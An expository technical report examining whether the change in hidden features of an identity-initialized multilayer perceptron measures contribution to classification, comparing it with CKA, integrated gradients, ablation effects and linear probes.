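# Feature change as a measure of contribution to classification in multilayer perceptrons

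## The claim and the background it needs

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network made of fully connected layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. TensorFlow's *Multilayer perceptrons for digit recognition with Core APIs* introduces the MLP as a network for problems with several classes, such as recognizing handwritten digits. The equations of an MLP fit on one line, but it is hard to say what a middle layer of a trained MLP has done to a particular image.

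Kubota, Hayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Layer-Wise Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks using Identity Initialization*, proposed an unusually direct way to measure contributions to classification in a multilayer perceptron (MLP). They start training from weights that leave the input almost unchanged. After training, they subtract the input from the output of a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the final answer) and interpret the difference as a contribution to the classification. Whether this interpretation is right depends on how an MLP reaches its answer and how training changes its weights.

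### From pixels to a class

Take a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. Its 784 brightness values, strung out in a row, form the input vector $x^0$. The network has $L$ layers, and the index $\ell$ counts them. Superscripts here are labels for layers, not powers. A hidden layer computes

$$x^\ell = \phi(W^\ell x^{\ell-1}), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L-1,$$

where $W^\ell$ is the layer's weight matrix and $\phi$ is its activation function, the simple nonlinear function mentioned above. Row $i$ of $W^\ell$ lists how much every entry of the previous layer counts towards entry $i$ of the new one. The vector $x^\ell$ holds the features at layer $\ell$, and the input itself counts as layer 0. Many MLPs also add an adjustable constant, a bias, to each weighted sum, but the 2021 equations have none.

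A multilayer perceptron needs an activation function between its weight matrices because they would otherwise collapse into a single matrix, and extra layers would add nothing. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Kubota and colleagues instead used hard-tanh, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips those outside that range to −1 or 1. This matters for their idea because if a weight matrix changes nothing, a hard-tanh layer passes on any input within that range unchanged, whereas a ReLU layer would replace every negative entry with zero.

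In an ordinary MLP the last layer produces one number per class, the class scores $z = W^L x^{L-1}$. With $C$ classes there are $C$ scores, and the highest one gives the network's answer. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}.$$

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 (own calculation). Adding the same amount to all three scores does not change the probabilities, so the decision depends only on the differences between scores. *Variational Classification* (2023) describes a softmax classifier as a fixed function that maps each input to a probability distribution over the classes through a sequence of intermediate representations, which is the subject of the 2021 proposal.

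The simplest case is a network with a single layer. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) reports an experiment with one that maps the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit directly to ten class scores, using 7,840 weights. The trained classifier labels 92.50% of the test images correctly. Each class has exactly one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as a 28 by 28 picture. The weights of a network with hidden layers can't all be viewed this way. One hidden layer that maps 784 features to 784 features has 614,656 weights (own arithmetic), and they connect features to features, not pixels to classes. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) makes the same point about AlexNet, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image instead of connecting every input to every output). The first layer's filters make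 sense as small colour images because their three channels are red, green and blue. In the hidden layers the channels no longer have such a meaning, and the nonlinear functions between layers can make a picture of the weights misleading.

### Training, and where it starts

Training adjusts the weights so that the correct class gets a high probability. The usual measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, which for an image of true class $y$ is

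$$E = -\log p_y.$$

In the example above, the loss is about 0.41 if the class with score 2 is correct and about 2.41 if the class with score 0 is correct. With no information to distinguish ten classes, equal scores give each a probability of one tenth and a loss of about 2.30. All three losses were calculated for this report.

Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a small increase in that weight, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

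$$W^\ell \leftarrow W^\ell - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial W^\ell}.$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. In practice the computer estimates the derivative from a small batch of images at a time and repeats the step many thousands of times.

For the class scores, the derivative $\partial E / \partial z_c$ is $p_c - 1$ for the correct class and $p_c$ for each of the others. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the derivatives are about −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09 (own calculation). A step of gradient descent therefore pushes the first score up and the other two down, with a stronger push on the wrong class that has the higher probability. For a weight further back, the derivative is the product of an error signal at the receiving end and the feature at the sending end. Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2021), in *ZerO Initialization*, write the derivative for a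 whole matrix as a sum of such products over the training images. A weight whose incoming feature is zero on every image therefore receives no update.

That last fact has a visible consequence in the single-layer digit classifier. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* compares cross-entropy with harmonic loss. Under harmonic loss, most weights on the pixels near the edge of the image end up almost exactly at zero, but under cross-entropy they do not. The accuracy is practically the same, 92.50% against 92.49%. A likely reason for the difference in weights (own inference, assuming the code stores black as zero) is that many edge pixels are black in every training image, so cross-entropy training never changes their weights, which keep their initial values. A picture of trained weights can therefore include values that training did not produce.

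More generally, after any number of steps a trained matrix equals the initial matrix plus the sum of all the updates. If the initial matrix is random, as it nearly always is, each entry combines a random starting value with the updates made to it. Zhao and colleagues call random initial weights the de facto practice across all architectures and tasks. Randomness keeps the units of a layer from starting out as copies of one another, which would then receive identical updates. It also has a drawback in deep networks, because the error signal is multiplied by one factor per layer on its way back from the class scores. A hundred factors of 0.9 shrink it to less than 0.00003 of its size, while a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply it by almost 14,000 (own arithmetic). These two failures are called vanishing and exploding gradients, and either can stop a deep network from learning.

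*Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (Hardt and Ma, 2016) points out that the standard practice of starting with weights scattered around zero makes it hard for a convolutional layer to preserve features that were already good. A layer that should leave its input unchanged has to learn to do so. Residual networks avoid this by adding each layer's input back to its output, so that a layer with all its weights at zero passes its input through unchanged.

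### What Kubota and colleagues claimed

Shohei Kubota, Hideaki Hayashi and Seiichi Uchida of Kyushu University and Tomohiro Hayase of Fujitsu's laboratory presented their work in June 2021 at ICASSP, a large annual conference on signal processing. About half of the five-page paper concerns trainability, meaning whether a very deep MLP can learn at all when its weights do not start at random. The other half concerns interpretation.

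They wanted a picture, at every layer, of what the network has done to the image and why. They attributed the difficulty to random initial weights, which embed the input in a different feature space at every layer. Feature 300 of layer 1 is a random mixture of all 784 pixels, feature 300 of layer 2 is a random mixture of those mixtures, and neither corresponds to pixel 300.

The proposed remedy is to start every weight matrix as the identity matrix times a constant near 1, so that the untrained network passes the image on almost unchanged. If training moves the weights only a little, it makes small edits to the image, which stays recognisable. The edits at any layer are the difference between that layer's features and the input, and the method uses this difference as its map of the contribution to the classification.

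A second change to the ordinary MLP keeps the classification separate from the image. Alongside the image coordinates, every layer has one extra coordinate per class, which starts at zero and accumulates that class's score layer by layer. Each layer therefore contains both the class scores so far and an altered image.

The paper's central claim, which concerns the altered image, is that the amount of variation "is expected to be the contribution to classification". Kubota and colleagues reason that a neural network gradually changes its internal features into discriminative ones, which separate the classes. "Expected" is a fair word here, because the argument infers what one difference means from what networks tend to do. In their conference slides, they make a stronger claim and put an equals sign between changes in the feature map and the contribution map at each layer. The experiments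 used 100-layer networks on small images of clothing, animals and vehicles.

The idea is appealing because it needs no second model to explain the first, and no extra calculation beyond a subtraction. Since the number of image coordinates never changes, the result at any layer can be reshaped into an image of the same size as the input. The idea also partly solves the problem of leftover randomness, because when the starting matrix is known and does almost nothing, whatever else the trained matrix does must come from training. Zhao and colleagues use the same decomposition for a different purpose, subtracting the identity from a trained matrix and studying what remains. A change that came from training may still not have helped the network to tell a shirt from a coat.

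No later work is known to cite, extend or replicate the paper. The slides listed two next steps: analyzing how the features change during learning, and applying the approach to other structures such as convolutional networks.

Identity initialisation has had more attention, but as a way to make training faster and steadier. Zhao and colleagues fill the initial matrices with only zeros and ones, up to a scaling factor. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their 50-layer residual network reached a test error of 23.43%, against 23.46% from a standard random start. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IDInit*, extended the identity matrix to layers whose input and output differ in size. Over five image-model set-ups on ImageNet, they measured an average accuracy gain of 0.55 percentage points, and the models needed 7.4 fewer passes through the data to reach 60% accuracy. They say the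 exact mechanism behind the improvement is still an open question. The models in both studies are mostly residual networks and transformers, not plain MLPs like the one of 2021. The results weaken the objection that an identity start is too great a handicap for practical use. They do not support reading feature change as contribution, because neither group tested that. Zhao and colleagues remark only that more reproducible training can help interpretability.

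### What has to be true

The claim depends on three matters of fact, and a trained network could satisfy any one of them without the others.

One question is whether the weights stay near the identity during training. Subtracting the input from a hidden layer compares feature 300 with pixel 300, which makes sense only if feature 300 still mostly carries pixel 300. Nothing in the update rule keeps the weights close to their starting values. Even if each entry of a matrix stays close to that of the identity, many small differences can add up to a considerable effect, and these effects can accumulate further in a network of 100 layers.

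The learned changes also may not all help with classification. The cross-entropy loss in the 2021 network depends only on the class scores at the last layer, and the slides label the image coordinates at that layer "No losses here". Training can still shape the image coordinates of earlier layers, because later layers use them to compute the scores. But an update that lowers the loss may alter a coordinate in a way that helps classify some images without helping classify the one displayed. The reason Kubota and colleagues gave, that networks gradually make their features discriminative, describes the tendency of a network as a whole and doesn't imply that every altered pixel in every image contributed to classification.

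Even if all the changes did serve classification, a larger change might not have a larger effect. The effect of a change on a class score depends on how heavily the later layers weight the coordinate in which it occurs. The brightest spots on a map of differences, which viewers notice first, may therefore not be the most important. For example, a change of 0.5 in a coordinate with a weight of 0.01 moves the score by 0.005, while a change of 0.1, which would hardly show on the map, moves it by 0.02 if the weight is 0.2, four times as much (own example).

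## What feature change measures

Feature change can mean either of two subtractions. The cumulative change at layer $\ell$ compares the features there with the input, and the per-layer change compares them with the features one layer earlier:

$$\Delta^\ell = x^\ell - x^0, \qquad \delta^\ell = x^\ell - x^{\ell-1}.$$

Both the per-layer change and the cumulative change can be displayed as pictures. The per-layer changes up to layer $\ell$ add up to the cumulative change, because every vector in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

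The 2021 paper calls the cumulative change a contribution map. But its argument starts from the per-layer change: if the weights are near the identity, each layer's output is a slight variation of that layer's own input. The wording on the slides by Kubota and colleagues could mean either change.

Research on how networks learn uses similar terms for a different quantity, the change in one layer's features between two moments of training. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) writes a layer's features as their initial value plus a change $\Delta h^\ell(x)$. In a randomly initialised network, this has little to do with the cumulative change $x^\ell - x^0$. Under identity initialisation the two are nearly equal (own inference), because layer $\ell$ would have produced something close to $x^0$ before training.

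### Steps that cancel

Take a network with two image coordinates and an input of $(0.4, 0.2)$, small enough that hard-tanh never clips anything (own example). The first two weight matrices are

$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Layer 1 adds the second coordinate to the first and produces $(0.6, 0.2)$. Layer 2 subtracts it and produces $(0.4, 0.2)$. The per-layer changes are $(0.2, 0)$ and $(-0.2, 0)$, each nearly half as long as the input, and the cumulative change at layer 2 is zero. This cumulative change is zero for every input that stays within the unclipped range, because the two matrices multiply to the identity.

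Layer 1's edit can affect the class scores even though the map at layer 2 is blank. In the 2021 network, the class scores at layer 2 depend on the image coordinates at layer 1. If the first coordinate has a weight of 1 in one class's score, that score increases by 0.6, compared with 0.4 without the edit. Layer 2 then removes the edit from the image coordinates, but the extra 0.2 stays in the score.

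Small steps can also add up, by an amount that depends on their directions. A hundred steps of length 0.01 give a cumulative change of length 1 if they all point the same way, 0.1 if each is at right angles to all the others, and zero if every second step undoes the one before (own arithmetic). The summed lengths of the per-layer changes are therefore only an upper limit on the length of the cumulative change. Finding out which layer changed the image requires the per-layer changes, because the cumulative change at layer 40 shows only the net effect of 40 layers.

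### What subtraction presupposes

Subtracting one vector from another requires both to have the same number of entries, so the difference between input and output is undefined when an MLP narrows from 784 pixels to 300 hidden features. Residual networks have the same problem with addition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) handles it by multiplying the input by a matrix that gives it the right size. The same method would make subtraction possible here, but the result would depend on the matrix.

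The widths must be equal and the entries must also correspond, but nothing in an ordinary MLP ensures that the entries do. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) explains why. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, and $P^\top$ its inverse, which restores their order. Inserting $P^\top P$ between a layer's output and the next layer's weights changes nothing, since the product is the identity. $P$ can then be absorbed into the first layer, where it reorders the units, and $P^\top$ into the next layer, where it reorders the weights to match. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) describes this as an operation that "just interchanges the axes of the intermediate vector".

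In a small example (own numbers), the input is $(0.8, 0.1, -0.3)$, the hidden layer's weight matrix is the identity, and a class score weights the three hidden features by 1, 2 and 0. The hidden features equal the input, so the change is zero, and the score is $0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0$. Swapping the first two hidden units, along with their outgoing weights, turns the hidden features into $(0.1, 0.8, -0.3)$ but leaves the score at $2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.8 = 1.0$. The score would also stay the same for any other input. But the change is now $(-0.7, 0.7, 0)$, and its length of 0.99 is greater than the input's length of 0.86. A layer of 784 units has $784!$ possible orderings, a number with 1,931 digits (own calculation), and each ordering gives its own map of change even though the network computes the same thing.

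*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes another way, besides reordering, to change a network's features without changing the function it computes. It applies to activation functions that satisfy $\sigma(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\sigma(z)$ for every positive $\alpha$, as ReLU does. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes that feature ten times as large but leaves the network's function the same. Hard-tanh rules this out wherever it clips, but it does allow a change of sign, since hard-tanh of $-a$ is minus hard-tanh of $a$ (own derivation). Reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit flips a feature of 0.5 to −0.5 without changing the output. So even in the kind of network that the 2021 paper used, the equations alone do not fix the difference between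 a hidden feature and a pixel. The match is plausible because the network starts from the identity.

### A large change with nothing learned

Suppose a layer has 784 inputs and 784 outputs, with weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/784$. Before the activation function is applied, each output is a weighted sum of all the pixels, with mean 0 and variance $\lVert x^0\rVert^2/784$, where $\lVert x^0\rVert$ is the input's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The expected squared length of the output vector is the sum of these 784 variances, $\lVert x^0\rVert^2$, so the layer preserves squared length on average.

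It does not preserve direction. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths: 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. Here the inner product of input and output has mean 0 and variance $\lVert x^0\rVert^4/784$, so the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{784} = 1/28 \approx 0.036$, on one side of zero or the other. That corresponds to an angle of 88 or 92 degrees. The length of the change then follows from the law of cosines:

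$$\lVert x^1 - x^0\rVert^2 = \lVert x^1\rVert^2 + \lVert x^0\rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert x^1\rVert\,\lVert x^0\rVert\cos\theta \approx 2\,\lVert x^0\rVert^2.$$

The change is about 1.4 times as long as the input, even though the layer has not been trained. This calculation is original to this report. Restoring hard-tanh would shorten the output somewhat but leave the average cosine between input and output at zero. Randomly reordering the pixels of an image whose mean is zero gives nearly the same length ratio and average cosine.

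The untrained layer also loses hardly any information. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss theorem, a random projection roughly preserves the distances between data points, so images that were distinct as pixels very probably remain distinct. *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* relies on this in a proof that begins with a random matrix. If we took feature change as a measure of what a layer does for classification, this untrained layer would get a very high value.

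A picture of the change can also look meaningful when it is not. If a layer multiplies every pixel value by 0.9, the change is $-0.1\,x^0$, a faint negative of the image in which a shirt's sleeves and collar would be plain to see (own example). A layer whose weights are all zero keeps nothing of the image, yet its change is $-x^0$, a full-strength negative. A recognisable garment in the picture is therefore weak evidence that the network picked out the garment.

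### Putting a number on the change

The obvious summary of the change is its Euclidean length. The square of this length is the sum of the squared entries of the map, so every pixel has a definite share in the total. Squaring gives large entries extra weight. A change of 1 in one coordinate out of a hundred has the same squared length as a change of 0.1 in all hundred, but the sum of absolute changes is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second (own example). *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares squared and absolute differences between neighbouring layers of language models to decide which layers to remove. These models are residual networks, not plain MLPs, but the arithmetic is the same. In one model, with a fifth of the layers to remove, both measures gave the same selection once each was combined with a cosine term, so the choice between them does not always matter.

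The cosine between input and features measures only direction. Scaling every pixel value in an image to a tenth leaves its cosine with the original at exactly 1. Chen and colleagues suspect that ignoring magnitude is one reason pruning by cosine alone sometimes fails badly. The length of the change and the cosine both compare input and features entry by entry, so they depend on the order of the hidden units.

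Other measures avoid this dependence by comparing how two layers arrange the same images relative to one another, rather than comparing features with pixels. If a table $X$ holds one layer's features for $m$ images, one row per image, then the matrix $XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every pair of rows. The matrix $YY^\top$ does the same for the other layer's table $Y$. Rotating a layer's features replaces $Y$ with $YQ$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, and leaves $YY^\top$ unchanged. Reordering the units is a special case of this. Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, compares such image-by-image matrices. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) describes it as checking whether the distances between pairs of images rank in the same order at both layers.

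Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the inner products themselves. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give its linear version, for tables whose columns each have mean zero, as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey that counts CKA among the most widely used measures of its kind, describes it as a cosine between the two centred image-by-image matrices. It runs from 0 to 1. The layers may have different widths, since only the number of images has to match.

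The next table compares a set of images with the result of applying each of five operations to every image. All values were calculated for this report, using 784 pixels and images with mean zero. The CKA value for the random layer assumes that the images vary as if along 30 equally important directions. It would be about 0.71 if they varied equally along all 784.

| Operation | Length of change ÷ length of input | Cosine | Linear CKA |
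|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink to 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip every sign | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Rotate at random | about 1.4 | about 0 | 1 |
| Reorder at random | about 1.4 | about 0 | 1 |
| Random Gaussian layer | about 1.4 | about 0 | about 0.98 |

Which transformations should leave a measure unchanged is debated. Kornblith and colleagues argue that rotating the features should, partly because reordering them must, and partly because rotating the activations does not alter the range of courses that training can take if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. They reject measures that are unchanged by every invertible linear transformation. They prove that such a measure gives the same score to any two layers of full rank whose width is at least the number of images, so it would be useless with 500 images and 784 features. Their argument from training does not apply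 when the weights start as the identity matrix (own inference). Rotating the features of one layer alone changes its starting matrix from the identity to a rotation, so the identity start singles out one way of matching up the layers.

A measure that ignores rotation cannot produce a map of change per pixel. It cannot show that pixel 300 changed more than pixel 12, because swapping the two corresponding hidden features must leave its result the same. CKA gives one number for a pair of layers and a whole set of images. Pointwise normalised kernel alignment, from *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023), also ignores rotation and gives one number per image, but none for a single coordinate. A compromise (own suggestion) would be to find the rotation that brings a layer's features closest to the pixels over many images, apply it,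 and then subtract. This would restore the map, but it would also count every rotation as no change, including any useful one learned in training.

Almudévar and Ortega argue that similarity is always relative to an observer, so two layers that look different to a rigid observer may look identical to one with more freedom to transform them. Plain subtraction corresponds to one of the most rigid observers. They also prove that two layers can hold different information about the image but the same information about the class, since a layer may drop details irrelevant to the task. So features may change a lot, even by a measure that ignores rotation, without the classes becoming easier or harder to tell apart.

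### Movement and progress

Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, also examined the direction of the change. They use the arccosine of CKA as a distance, so that each layer is a point on a high-dimensional sphere and the network is a path across it. The path starts at the pixels and heads toward the class labels, which are also a point on the sphere. The shortest route between the two is an arc, which serves as a reference for measuring each layer's progress toward the labels.

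The experiments used 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and convolutional networks of two families: residual networks and VGG, which has no skip connections. In an untrained residual network, the representation moves further from the input as depth increases, but its distance to the labels stays constant, and its progress along the arc is zero at every layer. A real network can therefore behave like the random Gaussian layer in the earlier example, and the method used to measure this is unaffected by reordering.

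After training, the layers move towards the labels, but most of their movement is still in other directions. For every 0.1 radians towards the labels, a block typically moves about 0.3 radians at right angles to that direction, and this ratio was similar in both families. Successive steps were also close to perpendicular to each other. Lange and colleagues reject chance as the explanation, even though random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, because the paths became slightly more jagged with training.

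The sideways movement may not be waste, since a sideways step could be necessary preparation for a later one. A network built from simple layers may also be unable to take the direct route. Lange and colleagues think this must be at least part of the explanation, because the space generally has more dimensions than a block has weights. They also concede that their distance may not reflect how hard it is to compute one layer from another. Still, if three quarters of the movement is not towards the labels (0.3 against 0.1, adding the two amounts), the amount of change is a poor guide to progress.

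### Why residual networks suit subtraction better

Each block of a residual network adds its output to a running vector. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, write this out for $L$ blocks, where $\mathcal{F}_i$ is the function that block $i$ computes:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} \mathcal{F}_i(x_i).$$

In a residual network, the per-layer change is exactly the output of one block, and the cumulative change is the sum of all the outputs so far. In a plain network, by contrast, the features are the input multiplied by one matrix after another, ignoring activation functions.

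It matters that the network actually performs the addition, because any layer of equal width can be written as its input plus a remainder. Entry 5 of the running vector carries over into entry 5 of the next one, whatever the block has learned. Any reordering of the entries would have to be the same at every block, or the additions would combine the wrong entries. Both vectors in the subtraction are then reordered in the same way, which shuffles the entries of the difference but does not change its length or its cosines (own derivation). This removes the ambiguity that spoils the comparison in an ordinary MLP.

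Scale is still partly arbitrary, because one can often multiply an entry by ten throughout the network and adjust the blocks' weights to compensate. The terms of the sum are also not independent. For example, block 8 computes its output from a vector that already contains the outputs of blocks 0 to 7, and it may cancel some of them.

The formula also requires, according to Kaiming He and colleagues, a skip connection that passes the vector on unchanged and no activation function after the addition. The original residual networks applied ReLU there, so the sum is only approximate for them. It fails at the few blocks that change the vector's dimension. Multiplying the skip connection by a constant can also shrink the input's coefficient. With a factor of 0.5 at each of 54 blocks, the coefficient falls to about $6 \times 10^{-17}$ (own arithmetic), leaving little of the input to compare the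 features with. A 110-layer network with that factor had a test error above 20% on CIFAR-10, against 6.61% with the unchanged connection.

The 2021 MLP has no skip connections, so entry 5 corresponds to pixel 5 only while the trained matrices still act roughly like the identity matrices they started as.

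## What contribution to a classification can mean

Even when feature 300 still corresponds to pixel 300, subtracting one from the other only gives an amount of change. Whether that change counts as a contribution depends on the definition, and researchers who study trained networks use the word in at least four senses. Contribution can mean the part of the class score that a layer adds directly (additive share), the gradient of the score integrated along the change (path attribution), the loss from removing the layer (removal effect), or the improvement in how well a simple classifier predicts the class from the features (gain in decodable information).

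A small example shows how far these can differ from feature change (own example, used throughout this section). A network has two features, which start at $(1, 1)$, and computes the score

$$s = 10x_2 - 10.5.$$

The value $s$ is the score of class A minus the score of class B, so a positive $s$ means class A. Layer 1 adds $(3, 0)$ to the features and layer 2 adds $(0, 0.1)$, which gives $(4, 1.1)$. The example leaves out hard-tanh, which would clip the 4 to 1, to keep the arithmetic short.

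Layer 1 changes the features by a distance of 3 and layer 2 by 0.1, so layer 1 makes about 97% of the summed change. But layer 1 alters only the first feature, which has no weight in the score. Layer 2 makes the other 3% and moves the score from −0.5 (class B) to +0.5 (class A), so it decides the class.

### Additive share

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the last layer's features, $s = w \cdot x^L + b$, and the features are the input plus the changes that the layers made. Then

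$$s = (w \cdot x^0 + b) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w \cdot \delta^\ell,$$

and the additive share of layer $\ell$ is $w \cdot \delta^\ell$. In the example $w = (0, 10)$, so layer 1 has a share of 0 and layer 2 a share of 1.0. The input's own term is −0.5, which completes the final score of 0.5.

The input's own term also contributes to the classification. A pixel that reaches the last layer unchanged has zero feature change, but it can still decide the class through its weight. The single-layer digit classifier described earlier, for example, never alters the image. Feature change can therefore only measure what the network's changes to the input contribute, not how important the pixels themselves are.

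Networks with skip connections suit this definition best because they add their layers' outputs together. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) splits the output of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, into the direct contributions of its layers. Most of the direct effect comes from the last four attention layers. Replacing the direct contribution of every fully connected block with its average over a dataset lowered classification accuracy by only 1 to 3%.

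### Path attribution

When later layers are nonlinear, the effect of changing a feature depends on its current value, so multiplying the change by the gradient at the end point can misstate that effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the product would give $x$ no credit.

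Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and multiplies the average by the change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions add up to the difference in output, $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, $F$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, and integrating this rate gives the total change.

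Sundararajan and colleagues applied this to input pixels, using a black image as the natural baseline for object recognition. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) extended the idea to hidden neurons and called the result conductance. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) then proved that conductance equals the same kind of integral taken over the hidden features, along the path those features follow as the input moves away from its baseline.

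To judge a layer's change, the obvious baseline is the set of features that the layer received (own adaptation). Let $F_\ell(x)$ be the final score when the layers after layer $\ell$ start from the features $x$. The path attribution of coordinate $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$a_i^\ell = \delta_i^\ell \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_\ell}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x^{\ell-1} + \alpha\,\delta^\ell\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

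The version for cumulative change replaces $x^{\ell-1}$ with $x^0$ and $\delta^\ell$ with the cumulative change. In the example, the gradient is $(0, 10)$ everywhere along the path, so the two layers again receive 0 and 1.0.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase of 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, averages over the orders in which the variables could change and assigns one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

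They also claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy a certain list of axioms, including completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that the claim is false as stated. It relies on a theorem about costs that never fall as demand rises, but a class score can fall as a feature rises. Adding another axiom makes the claim true. The choice of a straight line remains a convention, though a reasonable one.

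### Removal effect

The most direct test is to take the layer out. If layer $\ell$ passes its input on unchanged, the next layer receives $x^{\ell-1}$ instead of $x^\ell$, and the loss of score is

$$r^\ell = F_\ell(x^\ell) - F_\ell(x^{\ell-1}).$$

By completeness, this is exactly the sum of the path attributions $a_i^\ell$ over all coordinates (own derivation). So the two senses agree on a layer's total effect on the score, and path attribution also divides that total among the coordinates. The division doesn't predict the effect of resetting only some of the coordinates. Shrikumar and colleagues checked this on a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their activations on a black image, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' attributions. In the second layer, the average error was about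 75% larger for integrated gradients than for DeepLIFT, a faster method based on differences instead of gradients.

Removing layer 1 from the example leaves the score at 0.5. Removing layer 2 lowers it to −0.5 and changes the class. These effects match the additive shares only because no later layer responds to the change layer 2 made. Suppose a third layer reduces the second feature by 40% of its excess over 1. With all three layers, the second feature ends at 1.06 and the score is 0.1. Without layer 2, the score is −0.5, as before. The removal effect of layer 2 is now 0.6, although its additive share is still 1.0.

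*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this kind of gap in language models, which have skip connections and attention layers that a plain MLP lacks. If a component adds 0.5 to the score directly but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The gap can be large. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues compared the direct share with the effect of removal for every layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that ask for facts. For most prompts and layers, the effect of removal was smaller than the direct share. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also break later ones. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers.

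Later layers can compensate for a missing layer by following a fixed rule. The third layer in the example follows the same rule with and without layer 2, but has less to subtract when layer 2 is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this also happens in language models. In four models that judged statements true or false, they gradually weakened the signal of one or two important neurons instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those counteracted it even in the intact model. The proportional rule held only within the range of naturally occurring activations. The count of 52 also can't be used to estimate how common counteraction is in a whole network, because they had selected components whose weights pointed to words for true and false.

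Their work also shows that "taking out" is ambiguous. Researchers replace a component's output with zeros, its average, or its value for another input, and each choice removes a different amount of signal. For a network that starts from identity matrices, replacing a layer with the identity is the natural choice, because it also undoes what training did to that layer, apart from the constant near 1.

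### Gain in decodable information

The last definition concerns what someone could read from the features, whether or not the network itself uses it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, freeze a trained network and fit a linear classifier to the features of each layer:

$$f_\ell(x^\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(V_\ell x^\ell + c_\ell).$$

Training the probe's weights $V_\ell$ and constants $c_\ell$ does not change the network. The gain at layer $\ell$ is the probe's accuracy there minus its accuracy one layer earlier. Accuracy should be measured on images outside the probe's training set. By a standard result, a linear rule with 784 features can fit any assignment of two classes to as many as 785 images in general position, so a perfect score on the training images may be uninformative.

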